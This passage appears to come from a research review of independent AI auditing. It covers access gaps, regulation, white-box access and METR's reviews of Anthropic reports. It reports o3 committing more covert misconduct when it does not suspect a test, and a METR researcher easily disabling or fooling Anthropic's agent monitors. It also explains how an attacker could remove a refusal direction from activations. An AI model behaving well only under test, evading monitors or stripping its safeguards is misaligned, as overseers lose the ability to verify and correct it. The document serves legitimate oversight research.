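Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to verify such claims and the access independent verifiers get. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They think better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models, but that closing it for California's SB 53 would require access that nobody yet provides at scale. Singapore's AI Verify programme did best because it breaks many of its requirements into specific tests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for such requirements, including limits on bias.

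Seth and Sankarapu's logical point is sound, and Mahran proved a version of it for hidden abilities. Their ratings are less certain, because they checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal text, used secondary sources for the rest, and had to judge what access each entry implies. A company may comply with a law by documenting its procedures, without proving anything about its model's objectives, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they are not measuring legal compliance.

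One proposal is a voluntary pilot in which a developer would claim that its model reliably does something specific, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that disables the components responsible for the behavior, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three on sealed hardware and publish the result whether or not it supported the claim. The probe would need to score at least 95% on examples that weren't used to train it.

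This pilot wouldn't close the gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe, because it accepts only claims that a verifier can test on prepared examples, and "this model has no hidden objective" can't be tested that way. A probe could also score over 95% on those examples and then fail on an unfamiliar kind of lie, as Goyal and colleagues' probes did. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence. They would therefore require three different kinds of evidence. If the pilot fails, they would narrow what governments ask developers to prove, which would be worth doing even if nobody ran the pilot.

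Other researchers would design safeguards that limit the damage a model can do, whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this answers a different question, since the guarantee lasts only as long as the safeguards do. But a regulator who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe may find good safeguards easier to verify than good objectives.

### The case for deeper access, and the objections

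Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that evaluators don't know how to interpret a good result if they can't detect or suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

Apollo Research supports this with an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert misconduct rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary access couldn't have run either test, because both required editing the model's reasoning before it continued. Apollo Research also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which found unstated suspicion of a test in 6.5% of cases and stated suspicion in 0.8%.

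It recommends giving outside evaluators the raw chain of thought, activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses steering to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

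Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading companies, so it would benefit from this access. The o3 result is still good evidence for its main point. It also shows that an evaluator can learn a lot without access to the weights, since editing the reasoning was enough. Apollo Research plausibly claims that training can hide signs of a disposition in a model's outputs more easily than in its activations, but it cites no experiment that compares the two.

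Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have already used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of commercial models, extract training data and train competing models. Someone who obtained the weights would have the whole model. Training data and conversation logs can also contain private information about users. Methods for auditing a safeguard can help attackers too. For example, if an auditor finds the direction in the activations that makes a model refuse harmful requests, an attacker who learns of it could remove that direction so the model stops refusing.

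Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards could reduce these risks. Apollo Research suggests having evaluators work in isolated environments from which they can't take anything, but leaves the details to further research. Seth and Sankarapu think sealed hardware can already support probes and some other experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the cost is prohibitive for models above about 400 billion. Governments most want independent checks on these largest models.

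Evaluators could work on the developer's machines instead. That makes leaks less likely but leaves the developer in charge of the equipment and the evidence. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Auditors in the larger group could check one another's work, which is difficult when only one team has seen the evidence.

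Deeper audits also take computing power and staff time. Seth and Sankarapu would cap each audit in their pilot at about one day on a single high-end AI chip, partly so that auditors couldn't keep searching until something looked bad. Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could bargain over resources, with a company offering more queries in place of internal access. This would work well for an audit of a known bias but would be much harder for an unknown disposition, because researchers can calculate how many queries would make up for the missing access only if they can already measure the property.

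### What outside auditors get now

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and a code of practice describes how they can meet that duty. According to Apollo Research, the code calls for rigorous evaluations that cover loss of control and reduce the chance of a model deceiving its evaluators. It also asks developers to leave a margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations. Apollo Research wants the EU to specify what access counts as state of the art, so that outside evaluators don't have to accept less.

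California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues describe the definition as narrow, covering death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation and didn't trigger the reporting duty. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third parties to make safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu regard SB 53 as a retreat because it still addresses catastrophic risk but drops that independent check.

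Much of what outside evaluators see therefore depends on voluntary agreements, and METR's work for Anthropic shows how much these can vary. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places.

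METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also drew on non-public material but was more critical. METR thought the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. An outside reviewer could thus challenge a company's safety argument and expect the company to respond. But this kind of review is mainly a check on an argument. If nobody at the company has tested how its assistant treats veterans, a reviewer won't find anything about it in the company's documents.

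In another project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misconduct. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed. That conclusion was reasonable in June, but it is weaker if models can plan more of an attack without writing anything down, as later tests of Astra suggest they might.

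Auditors may also see evidence that they can't publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. Readers therefore know whether they are missing part of the case, although they still have to trust METR's judgement about what was important.

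Companies have begun to offer closer access. Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026, and OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four outside assessors. Neither announcement settles how much of their evidence outside evaluators can publish. Goyal and colleagues cite an October Reuters report of a fight over this.

### How good experts think oversight is

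The UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight*, from May 2026, examines how well anyone, including the companies that build AI systems, can oversee them. Taylor and four colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities, and combined the interviews with a review of research and their own analysis.

UK AISI concludes in its summary that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. Taylor's verdict, which he doesn't attribute to the experts, was "Not great, not terrible". Both judgements depend on a set of techniques that includes reading the chain of thought and probing activations. An outside auditor who receives only a model's answers can't use either technique, so she has less reason for confidence than the developer does.

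The experts and the research literature support a much gloomier forecast. Taylor and his colleagues identify more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. Models could do more of their reasoning in activations instead of text, get better at behaving well only during tests, or develop internal concepts that people don't share. In their report, "likely" means they see a 55% to 75% chance of a problem reaching the stated severity before AI systems can fully automate AI research. Many properties that oversight depends on aren't routinely measured, so some of the decline could go unnoticed.

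The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in activations will replace today's designs, and whether developers can prevent harm just by monitoring a model's actions and blocking suspicious ones. They also disagreed about whether staged temptations to misbehave give meaningful evidence of how a model would behave in real use. Many thought that, with enough work, training models to be honest about themselves could become a central part of oversight, but others doubted that the honesty would last outside training.

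Twenty-five interviews are more useful for identifying what specialists worry about than for estimating a probability. The report also came out before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's release of Astra. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is better at solving problems without it, which is early evidence for the forecast.

Taylor and his colleagues want developers to say which properties their safety claims depend on, and to measure and forecast changes in those properties. They also want developers to avoid training against their most informative sources of evidence, and to keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. An outside auditor could check much of this from the developer's records, without access to the model's weights.
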